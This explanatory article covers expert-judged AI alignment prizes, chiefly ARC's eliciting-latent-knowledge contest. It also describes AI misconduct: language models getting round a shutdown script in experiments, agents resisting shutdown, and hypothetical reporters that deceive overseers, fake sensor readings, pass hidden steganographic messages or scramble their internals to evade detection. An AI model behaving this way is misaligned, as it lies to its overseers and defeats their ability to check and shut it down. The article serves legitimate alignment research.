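# Expert-judged prizes for conceptual AI alignment problems

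## What is an expert-judged alignment prize, and why use one?

An expert-judged alignment prize is a cash award for ideas about how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend. One person or a small panel reads the entries and decides which are best, rather than relying on a benchmark score or verified proof. Sponsors have used such prizes mostly for theoretical problems, where researchers do not yet agree on what a solution would look like.

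The main expert-judged alignment prizes date from 2017 to 2023. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between November 2017 and January 2019, according to the dates on the LessWrong forum's index page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, offered prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to report truthfully what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The AI Alignment Awards opened two contests in late 2022 and named the winners in July 2023. ALTER, a research group, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to its mathematical research programme before 1 October 2023.

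### What makes an alignment problem conceptual

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests, rather than what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls "unintended and undesirable goals". This is difficult partly because developers build modern systems by rewarding a neural network for good results over many rounds of trial and error, instead of writing out its goals by hand. Several quite different goals may earn the same reward.

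A conceptual alignment problem is one that researchers work on mainly through argument, definition and proof rather than experiment, because they have no agreed test of success. Two examples are goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem, the subjects of the two AI Alignment Awards contests.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. Their agent, a program that learns by trial and error, earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It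 had learned something closer to "go right" than "get the coin", and the researchers could not have told the two apart from its training score. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but that fix depended on knowing which two goals the training had confused. Preventing or detecting the failure is harder when nobody knows that in advance.

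The shutdown problem is how to design a capable AI system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires that the agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The difficulty is combining good shutdown behaviour with competence, since a machine that does nothing never interferes with its off switch. An agent that expects to achieve more while running has a reason to keep people away from the button, and an agent that expects to do better switched off has a reason to press it. Thornley proved that, under six conditions on how an agent forms preferences and plans ahead, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to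 prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will reliably press the button.

Researchers run experiments on both problems but do not agree about what the results show. Even in CoinRun, both "run to the right" and "run to the tall wall at the end" fitted the agent's behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. The ambiguity is worse outside toy games. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), nobody can yet demonstrate conclusively that a supposed case of goal misgeneralization involves a wrongly learned goal, and it is often hard to tell such a case from a loss of skill. Definitions of goal misgeneralization also differ. The one in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) covers any kind of machine learning and requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. Langosco and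 colleagues' definition covers only reinforcement learning (training by reward) and does not include that requirement.

The shutdown problem is a clearer example of this. Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive test so far, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting the next task. Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about how AI systems would behave when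 their actions would cause a catastrophe, since the models were only doing maths and one of the thirteen accounted for most of the persistent resistance. Someone more worried than Thorstad could reply that clearer instructions might not work on stronger models, and more runs of the same experiment would not end that disagreement.

The experts also define the goal differently. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, asked for "corrigible" agents, which accept correction as well as shutdown, do not deceive their programmers, and repair their own safety measures when these break. Thorstad asks for less than Thornley. He drops the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume that it is bad for a dangerous system to invite its own shutdown. A system that presses its own button when it is about to do great harm would therefore fail Thornley's test but could pass Thorstad's.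 In *Human Control* (2023), an agent "solves" a shutdown problem if the expected value of the outcome to the human is not negative.

### Grants, prizes and tests

A funder can support work on a problem like this with a grant, paid in advance based on the applicant's plan and record, or with a prize, paid afterwards for work the judges can read. The AI Alignment Awards involved both. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended a $75,000 grant to the organisers for a contest on the shutdown problem, and the organisers then paid the entrants whose finished essays the judges liked.

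With a grant, the funder loses money if the work produces nothing. A prize shifts that risk to the entrants, who lose their time if their entry fails. But a prize is also more accessible to people without a track record, because the judge assesses a piece of work instead of predicting what an applicant will do. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards described people who had never done alignment research as their main target audience.

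A prize can also reward work that nobody commissioned. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in awards for completed research on 30 September 2026, on top of $27,000 in July. There was no contest. Max Harms, who manages the fund behind the awards, wrote that they reflected only his "single perspective" and that readers should not take the exact sums too seriously.

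Some prizes need no opinion of this kind because an objective test decides the winners. ARC's 2026 contest with the competition platform AIcrowd has prizes of both types. Contestants write a program that reads the weights (internal numbers) of a randomly generated neural network and predicts the network's average output over random inputs, within a fixed computation budget. A grader runs each program on networks the contestant has never seen and measures the error. Under AIcrowd's published rules, the "Best Score" prizes are awarded "solely based on grader performance", so anyone who ran the same grader on the same programs should get much the same ranking.

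The contest also has a prize for the best algorithmic idea, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give ARC discretion to award it to the method it thinks most improves understanding of the problem. Scores count to some extent, but two careful judges could reasonably choose different winners because the decision also depends on judgment.

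### The case for judgment

If a test is available, it is easy to repeat, and a losing entrant can check the result. The argument for using judges anyway starts from what happens to a field that has no test.

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI risk, argued in 2022, while urging people to enter ARC's contest, that alignment theory has no natural feedback loops to tell researchers whether an insight is important. He thought a theorist could very easily spend years on "fake progress", writing down one important-seeming idea after another. The field was also so young that it offered little mentorship. He liked ARC's way of working because it supplied some of the missing feedback. ARC's researchers counted an idea as failed once they could think of any way for it to fail, so they could reject many ideas quickly.

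Karnofsky was hardly neutral, since he thought highly of ARC's researchers and wanted to help ARC hire. His argument is still a good one, and it shows that theorists need some outside check. But it doesn't show that a panel's opinion is a reliable check, because the judges come from the same field and have lacked the same feedback. If the whole field is mistaken about what progress looks like, a prize will reward work that shares the mistake.

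The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards gave a more practical defence in the comments under their announcement. Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher, expected the judging to be fair but worried that the large sums, the subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would together look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He contrasted the awards with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he was helping to run, and which had a partly quantifiable rubric, a larger panel and extra reviewers from outside it. The organisers agreed that, other things equal, precise criteria and a diverse panel are better. But they thought many core problems in alignment, including the two in their contests, had "not been sufficiently well-operationalized" for precise criteria at that stage.

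The organisers have the stronger argument about criteria. Inverse scaling means that a language model gets worse at a task as it gets larger, which researchers can plot on a graph. Nobody had a comparable graph for the shutdown problem, and the organisers were offering money to anyone who could define that problem more rigorously. Their defence of the panel is weaker, because a contest can recruit a broader set of judges whether or not it can measure anything.

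Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, rejected the premise. He considered the technical side of the problem "mostly solved" and listed papers, some of them his own, that define a form of corrigibility mathematically and then show that a particular agent has it. If he is right, a verified proof could replace the panel, at least for the shutdown contest. But a proof establishes only that an agent has the property as its author defined it. Soares, Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether that is the property people wanted, and no proof checker can decide this. Judges would still have to, though it is a narrower question than the one they face with essays.

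A test can also reward the wrong thing. ARC hoped its 2026 contest would produce methods that work out a network's behaviour from its internal structure, and was less interested in methods that rely heavily on running the network on many sample inputs. But the scoring did not take this preference into account. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, and the organisers responded by changing the shape of the networks to make the other approach more competitive. Even a contest with a grader depends on expert opinion, because somebody has to judge, when the sponsor designs the test, whether it measures what matters.

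Still, the change of method at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is some evidence that expert judgment suits an early stage of research. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC welcomes being able to make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score, and it ties most of the prize money to that score. A footnote describes its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

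Experts who judge an alignment prize may be assessing solutions to a problem they have not solved themselves, so it is not obvious that they would recognise a correct one. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that, for every training strategy its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which it would fail.

Experts can judge proposals for problems they haven't solved, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. ARC's contest relied on this, since its judges looked for a way to break each proposal and did not need a solution of their own to compare it with. This method is better at rejecting proposals than at confirming them. A judge who finds a flaw has shown that the proposal fails and can explain why to the entrant, but when a judge finds none, the proposal may be a solution or the judge may have missed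 something. A good idea in an unfamiliar form can also lose because nobody on the panel understands it, which gives people less reason to attempt one.

In practice, judges rarely had to recognise a complete solution, because the sponsors did not expect any. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards told newcomers this, and invited new definitions and new obstacles as well as proposals. In a comment published with the results, one of the judges, John Wentworth, wrote that the proposal in an entry that won $11,000 "isn't particularly promising", but he was impressed by how well the entrant understood one part of the problem.

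## What did a proposal have to do to win the ELK prize?

To win a prize in ARC's 2022 contest, an entrant had to describe a way of training an AI model to answer questions honestly, and the method had to survive every objection that ARC had already published. A method that ARC could defeat only with a new objection still qualified, so entrants did not have to solve the problem. Most of the published objections concern one imaginary vault, so the rules are hard to understand without knowing about it.

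### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and mechanical defences, which the system can combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner can only watch through a camera. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. Humans rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to a video that looks good.

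A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. If humans reward every video in which the diamond seems safe, they reward this one too, and the AI may learn to help the thief or to fake the picture itself. Christiano and colleagues thought adding more cameras was sensible but did not want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might get around any set of sensors. They also thought it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

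Their alternative was to ask the AI. To forecast what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to represent the hacking somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering even though the video shows no sign of it, and ARC called this latent knowledge. The reporter is an extra component that shares the predictor's internal calculations, and humans train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

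Humans can supply correct answers only when they are confident about what happened, so the obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, including clumsy tampering that anybody would notice, and hope that it stays honest in cases humans can't follow. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

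The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal, following a comparison in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What has happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has stolen the diamond and faked the camera picture | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

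The training data contain cases like the one in the top row, where what a human believes is also true. They don't contain the theft with a correct label, because the labellers would believe the video too. Both reporters therefore get the same training score, and nobody can predict which one training will produce. But if a labeller misjudges even one case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the honest reporter.

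### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers worked on this problem as a game between two players, and the contest invited the public to join in. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how the humans answer questions. The builder then describes what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that the training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world makes no sense, or that the training would favour the honest reporter after all. If the argument holds, the breaker has to find a different counterexample, and otherwise the builder has to find a different method.

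Christiano and colleagues worked through several rounds on paper. In one, the builder asks a human to operate the vault and try to fool other humans who are watching. The operator knows what she did, so she can label a video correctly even when it fools everyone else, and a reporter that simulates the watchers will get those videos wrong. The breaker answers with a better simulator, which checks for every trick a human might have thought of. This reporter labels all the operator's videos correctly and fails only when the AI uses a trick that depends on something no human understands, such as an undiscovered way for transistors to corrupt a computer's memory.

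The builder next proposes giving the humans AI assistants that speed up science, so that human understanding catches up with the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants were safe and honest. The breaker still wins because teaching humans everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. ARC counted this as a failure because it wanted a method that added little to the cost of training. The finished model also had to run about as fast as an ordinary one and do its original job about as well. Without those conditions, developers who cared less about honesty could build a stronger system for the same money.

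To win, a breaker had to find a case in which the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, but every counterexample so far had been a clear one, in which the model correctly predicted the visible effects of an event while denying that the event had happened. For example, if the AI predicts a picture of a diamond because it is about to put a convincing fake on the pedestal, and then reports that the real diamond is still there, few people would dispute that it knew the answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought that developing methods good enough to make this debatable would itself be significant progress.

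The breaker only had to describe a possible world in which the proposal failed, not a likely one. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that its failures are possible, and leaves the builder to prove that they cannot happen. One reason for being so strict was the fear that a method that works on AI systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little time to find another. The other was that a researcher can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. A drawback of this approach is that it can reject a method that would have worked on every system anyone actually builds. Alexander warned his readers that many of the objections would look speculative or nitpicky.

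### What was on the list of counterexamples

Most of ARC's counterexamples assume, for simplicity, that the AI and the human each understand the world through a Bayes net, a network of nodes that stand for facts, with arrows showing which facts depend on which others. Given the values of some nodes, such as what the camera has shown so far, one can calculate how probable the values of the rest are.

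The difficulty comes from a mismatch between the two networks. A human's network might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translating between these two is easy, since the reporter only has to find the diamond's coordinates and identify which human category they fall into. Christiano and colleagues worried more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's nodes don't match any concept a person would recognise. They accepted that no real AI would reason with a single tidy network. But some systems might reason partly in this way, and they saw no reason why a sound method should fail when the predictor was simple.

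The Alignment Research Center published a list of nine features that such a world might have. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or argue that some were impossible or could not occur together. Each feature is easier to understand alongside the idea it was meant to defeat.

One idea was to penalise complicated reporters during training. This ought to favour a direct translator, which only needs something like a dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to model how a person reasons about the world. But the predictor's network may be far larger and more complicated than the human's, and the dictionary has to grow with it. If the predictor represents a room as a pattern of physical fields, for instance, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and so on up to the number of people in the room. The model of the human stays the same size, so beyond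 some point the human simulator is simpler than the translator and the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar problem, because translation may require looking up a large part of an enormous network, while the human simulator reasons with a small one. ARC was less sure about this objection, because a simulator might be slow if the training questions required difficult reasoning, and ARC could not rule out that an entrant would find a way to generate such questions. ARC included this caveat in its published list, so a careful reader could see which objection was weakest.

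A model may also be able to predict what the humans will believe before it has worked out the truth. Christiano and colleagues had considered rewarding reporters that draw on the early stages of the predictor's calculation, before it has produced the forecast video that a human simulator needs. Their counterexample was a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is clear that the humans will think the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter rewarded for using the early stages can therefore answer "safe" without working out whether the theft happens.

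The predictor may also be huge but easy to describe, like a simulation of physics in which a few laws govern an enormous number of atoms. This defeats a cleverer test of honesty, in which researchers connect the reporter to a different predictor. An honest translator works only with its own predictor, so it should produce gibberish, while a human simulator needs only the video and should carry on as before. Alexander compared the test to giving a suspect translator of Chinese a recording in Klingon. ARC objected that a dishonest reporter could memorise what its own predictor looks like and deliberately produce gibberish when connected to any other. If the predictor has a short description, memorising it is very easy.

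The last part of the list concerns tampering that nobody can detect. Several researchers had suggested using extra sensors or later experiments to look for tampering. In reply, the Alignment Research Center imagined an AI that secretly builds many tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If somebody broke an egg to check that it was real, the machines could make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

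Another suggestion was that humans could learn to recognise the early steps of secret tampering, because it probably resembles visible tampering. ARC replied with an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it chose in advance. Normally, changing one action could turn secret tampering into a failed, visible attempt. Here, changing any of the 50,000 actions cuts the power before any tampering happens, so humans have no similar attempts to learn from. ARC called this example extreme and also offered a milder one, in which an AI has to prepare for chaotic influences in its surroundings, so a small early change alters which actions are possible later.

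### The rules and the money

The proposals about extra sensors and experiments predated the contest. When ARC announced the prizes, it paid for several existing proposals, giving $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It then added the relevant counterexamples to its list, and later entries had to address them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised $5,000 for any proposal that it thought would need a new counterexample to defeat it. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. It offered sums in between for promising ideas that it already knew about, and for entries that contributed a new counterexample, clarified some part of the problem or were interesting in another way. ARC's rules and Alexander's account of the contest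 both give $50,000 as the maximum for new entries, though some web summaries mention a $100,000 ELK prize.

ARC was willing to pay for ideas it already had because the contest was partly a way to find and train people who could work on the problem. Someone who rediscovers a good idea has shown much the same ability as someone who has a new one.

If several entries relied on a similar idea, the rules let ARC post the idea publicly, with credit and a counterexample that every later entry had to handle. This saved ARC from paying repeatedly for one idea, but it made the prize harder to win as the contest went on. A method that would have earned $5,000 in the first days might earn nothing a few weeks later. This put people who needed longer to understand the problem at a disadvantage, which they could reduce only by following the comments.

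Entrants could submit several proposals, but they did not win a separate prize for each. ARC guaranteed them at least the prize for their best entry and warned that the total might not be much higher. Members of ARC's board could not win. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC would have awarded $15,000 for proposals from Holden Karnofsky, the grant-maker who had urged others to enter, if he had not been on the board.

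ARC helped entrants judge their chances. Anyone could email a rough outline, and, if time allowed, ARC would reply that it qualified, might qualify after a particular issue was fixed, was hard to understand, was probably off track, or definitely did not qualify. People could also ask basic questions in public. In *Consider trying the ELK contest*, Karnofsky listed this as one of the contest's attractions, and another was that an entrant only had to make one move in a game that already contained several examples. He also expected most players to spend more than half their time working out the rules.

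ARC also published guidance for entrants, in which it doubted that better training data alone could solve the problem, since a human simulator can match any data that humans can label. It therefore preferred methods that examined the inside of the model, and said it would hold methods that only penalised bad answers to a higher standard. An entrant who proposed a penalty to favour the direct translator was supposed to have in mind at least one concrete world, with all the listed features, in which the penalty worked. Vague ideas were acceptable if the entrant also showed why the whole category would fail. Otherwise the proposal had to be precise enough for ARC to understand how to carry it out.

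ARC warned entrants that the rules of the game were not fully precise and that it would award the prizes at its own discretion.

### A narrower question for the judges

ARC's judges asked whether the objections already on their list defeated a proposal, which was easier to decide than whether it solved the ELK problem. They could check the proposal against the list item by item and give a reason for each rejection. Entrants could do the same before submitting. Two people who had read the list would probably disagree less often about whether a proposal survived it than about whether the proposal was important, but they would still sometimes disagree. ARC admitted afterwards that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls".

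The narrower question also let ARC pay people without waiting for a full solution, which might never come. When ARC published the problem, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed. In April 2022, after the contest, Xu put the chance of a full solution at "maybe 1/3rd", in a summary that Alexander quoted that July. A contest that rewarded only complete solutions might well have paid nobody, and entrants would have learned little about how close they had come.

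But this design made the verdict depend on the judges' own list of counterexamples. A weak proposal could win because ARC had not yet written down the objection that would defeat it. ARC could tolerate this mistake, since its $5,000 bought a new counterexample. The opposite mistake was worse for entrants, because a method that would help with real AI systems could be rejected over an objection about a world nobody expects to live in. ARC had claimed only that its counterexamples were possible, not that they were probable.

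It was also harder for outsiders to judge whether a proposal qualified for the larger prizes. Anyone could compare a proposal with the nine features, but only ARC knew which ideas it had already considered and which it found promising. An entrant hoping for $50,000 therefore depended on the knowledge and taste of ARC, which Karnofsky described at the time as consisting of Christiano and Xu.

The list also could not correct a mistake in how ARC had set up the problem. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the approach avoided the hard part. He expected that an AI might quite suddenly become far more capable, through something other than the gradual training ARC had in mind, and begin to use concepts its reporter could not interpret. A reporter that kept up would have to become far more capable itself, and somebody would then have to make sure it was still honest.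 Christiano and colleagues would disagree about how likely such a jump is. The contest could not settle this, because a proposal could pass all nine of ARC's tests without addressing Soares's objection.

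## How did ARC sort the 197 ELK proposals?

ARC judged the entries in two batches. The first contained the 30 proposals, from 25 people, that arrived before 14 January 2022, and ARC awarded $70,000 for them. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives the number of winners as eight but lists only seven people. Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with Holly Mandel, so ARC may have counted Hilton twice. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks.

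ARC had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in February. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but no proposal won $50,000. The rules had not offered less than $5,000 for new entries, so ARC added the honourable mentions to reward entries that fell short of the bar for a prize.

ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families that shared an idea, and for each family it described how the training could still produce a dishonest reporter. An entry's result depended mostly on what ARC had to assume to defeat it. ARC did not publish the proposals, though it encouraged entrants to post their own.

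### Rewarding a reporter that helps another AI

ARC listed 29 prize-winning entries by family, including two from Karnofsky, whom it could not pay. Sixteen share the idea of rewarding the reporter if its answers are useful to a second AI. This idea improves on a simpler one that earned only honourable mentions.

A direct translator's answers vary more than a human simulator's because they change with what really happened, even when the footage looks the same. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding variety, for example by scoring reporters on how hard their answers are to predict. But a dishonest reporter can also give varied answers by using the numbers inside the predictor as a source of randomness to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave only the best of these entries an honourable mention.

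An improved version rewards variety in the reporter's answers only when it is informative. A second AI uses the answers to perform a task, and the reporter earns a reward if they help. In most versions, the second AI has to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. In others, it has to predict future footage, or defend or tamper with sensors. A reporter that guesses, using activations as a source of randomness, does reveal something about them, but recovering that information may take more computation than the second AI has. The direct translator seems to give the same kind of information in a simple, usable form.

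A dishonest reporter can get round this by steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. It might say "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "on the pedestal is the diamond", and the second AI could learn that the two wordings stand for different things. Ten such choices could encode any of 1,024 messages. The reporter could also answer yes or no according to a private code when humans don't know the answer to a question. Neither trick requires much computation. ARC thought that channels like these are "essentially always available", so it did not count them as a substantive new assumption about the world. Proposals that could be broken this way got an honourable mention.

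To win a prize, an entrant had to close these channels. Some stripped out everything except an answer's meaning, or allowed only a few possible answers to each question. Others required answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

The dishonest reporter then has to hide its message in which consistent story it tells. ARC's simplest example was the dark side of the moon. Nothing the camera shows depends on what is happening there, so the reporter can give any description of it without contradicting itself. Avoiding questions unrelated to the vault would fix this, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering has happened. The reporter could answer even that question in whatever way best carries its message.

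ARC conceded that a reporter might not be able to do this with a realistic amount of computation. But it could imagine cases where this was possible, and it treated their existence as a further pessimistic assumption, which was enough for a prize. Two entrants with the same basic idea could therefore receive different amounts, $1,000 or at least $5,000, depending on whether they had dealt with the phrasing of the answers.

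Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize in this family for the proposal they describe in *ELK contest submission*. Their predictor can make forecasts only by questioning the reporter. If the reporter is a human simulator, it loses most of what the AI knows, and the forecasts get worse whenever a good one requires more than human understanding. They saw that the two components might pass hidden information to each other, or that the predictor might simply ask what the original input was. To counter this, they proposed penalising long or unpredictable answers, and questions and answers that did not look human. When a sceptical reader later doubted that hidden messages had any simple remedy, they argued that penalising unpredictability would discourage arbitrary variations in wording, but agreed that it would not solve the general problem.

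This exchange bears on the verdict because ARC had to decide whether an entry's remedy closed the easy channel before it could ask whether defeating the entry required a new assumption. The reader wasn't sure the remedy did, and ARC published no analysis of individual remedies.

Another winner, Hoagy Cunningham, accepted ARC's account of the flaw and tried to repair it. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* proposes making the AI regularly write down its picture of the world in human terms. Another model then rephrases these notes without changing their meaning, which destroys any code in the phrasing. To deal with the harder counterexample, Cunningham suggested training several AIs separately and making one read another's notes. Each would probably have developed a different private code, so only the ordinary meaning would get through. Cunningham expected the codes to converge eventually,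 and also expected ARC to object that the system would be too complicated to run competitively. That objection would have been the next move in the builder-breaker game, but the contest was over.

### New ways to cheat and new assumptions about the world

Another family of proposals earned honourable mentions, although the cheating involved was more inventive. A human simulator has to contain some model of how people reason, so entrants proposed looking for that model. For example, researchers could train a second model to predict other things about human behaviour from the reporter's internal workings. If it learned easily, the reporter was probably simulating a human, and training would penalise the reporter.

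ARC's counterexample was a human simulator that scrambles its workings so that nothing else can make use of them. Cryptographers have studied an extreme form of this, called indistinguishability obfuscation, and ARC noted that many people think it is possible. Much simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the actual proposals. If simulating a human is far simpler and faster than translating honestly, training might well produce such a reporter, because the simulator would still be simpler and faster than the translator even with the scrambling added.

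Two entrants extended ARC's idea of penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. They proposed also penalising any reporter that researchers could easily adapt to work with other predictors, but the same scrambling defeats this version too.

ARC did not say why these entries fell below the line, but the rules suggest a reason. A proposal had to force the breaker to specify something new about the test case, meaning the imagined world in which the proposal fails. The scrambled simulator is a new trick for the reporter, but it requires only a world with a large gap in difficulty between simulation and translation, and that gap was already on the list of nine features. An entrant could still have misunderstood this, because in the same paragraph ARC promised a prize for a strategy that "requires a new counterexample", and a new way of cheating sounds like one.

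At least one proposal of this sort did not win a prize, and the entrant described it below the Alignment Research Center's announcement. It would train a component to lie deliberately whenever humans would believe the lie, then penalize the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation. Like the others, it tried to catch a dishonest reporter by comparing it with something known to model human beliefs.

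### Continuity

ARC listed one winner, Sam Marks, for the idea that an honest reporter's answers should not jump when the world changes only slightly.

ARC illustrated it with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. The robber tries repeatedly, raising the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. Suppose the screen goes up between two frames on the tenth attempt, so the camera never records it being raised. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and a direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts, then abruptly says it is safe in the tenth.

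A training method could penalise jumps like this, but it needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious choice is the distance between the predictor's internal states. ARC replied that the predictor might store what it knows as sentences, and adding "not" to one of them would barely change the internal state but greatly change the world it describes. An honest translation of such a predictor would be full of jumps, and the human simulator could easily be smoother.

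One could instead train the predictor to represent the world smoothly, but it is unclear whether a smooth representation always exists. ARC also pointed out that physical events can be abrupt, since a slight change in a ball's momentum may put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that solved this, and no entrant had supplied one.

The counterexample depended on whether similar internal states of the predictor describe similar worlds, which none of the nine features on the original list covered.

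### Using fewer parts of the predictor

Six of the listed entries relied on the fact that an honest reporter and a human simulator need different information from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues had already tried to exploit this difference by penalising reporters that use late stages of the predictor's calculation, and the six entries looked for other ways to exploit it.

Some proposals let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to look at, and penalised it for each one. Others also trained a "reconstructor", a model that tries to work out the footage from the same parts, and penalised the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded. But it sometimes takes less information to know what a human will believe than to know what is true. In those cases the reporter minimises its penalty by looking at the parts that reveal what the human will believe, and it gives a dishonest answer.

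Other entries assigned a small, fixed set of activations to each question. This works if the predictor always stores information about the pedestal in the same place. But if the predictor keeps a running list of claims in some internal language, where it stores a fact may depend on which other facts it has inferred and in what order. A reporter limited to fixed activations would then often find nothing relevant. Avoiding this requires letting the reporter choose its activations, which brings back the earlier problem.

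Entrants also proposed giving each of many reporters a random subset of activations, hoping that some subsets would be enough for honest translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, because any subset large enough for the translator would almost certainly be large enough for the simulator too.

ARC found this family the hardest to place. The counterexample for reporters that choose their own activations was very close to the published one about the robber who tampers with the camera first. The reporter saves computation by answering early in the published version, and uses fewer activations in the new one. ARC wrote that the two were "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and that it was a little ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize.

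Most of these entries also included other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample, so ARC seldom had to settle the question. It did not say what happened to the rest. The rules could not settle the question because they did not define when two counterexamples are the same. A strict judge would say that the entrants should have anticipated the published objection, even if a lenient judge thought they had met every listed condition. A lenient ruling was worth at least $4,000 to an entrant who would otherwise have received an honourable mention.

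### Training reporters in sequence

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the pair of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing to build up to a powerful predictor by training a series of predictors, each a little more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. The complexity penalty would apply only to the difference between one reporter and the next.

Some invented numbers show why this might help. Suppose it takes 100 units of description to specify a human simulator and 1,000 to specify an honest translator for the final predictor. A penalty on total complexity favours the simulator. But if the translator grows over 50 stages, each adding 20 units, then updating the honest reporter at each stage takes less description than replacing it with a simulator. The first predictor is simple enough that honest translation should be the easiest way to answer questions about it, so the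 reporter would start out honest and stay honest. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest, because small updates are enough to preserve honesty.

The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely different way of thinking. Christiano and colleagues had used the Game of Life as an illustration, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A predictor could follow every cell, or it could follow "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no method halfway between these, but a predictor can still move smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and slowly giving the new one more weight. The honest reporter cannot change gradually, because it needs a whole new dictionary as soon as the new method has any weight. If the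 dictionary takes 300 units and a human simulator takes 100, adding the simulator is the smaller change, and the resulting reporter is honest about some of the predictor's thinking and simulates a human for the rest.

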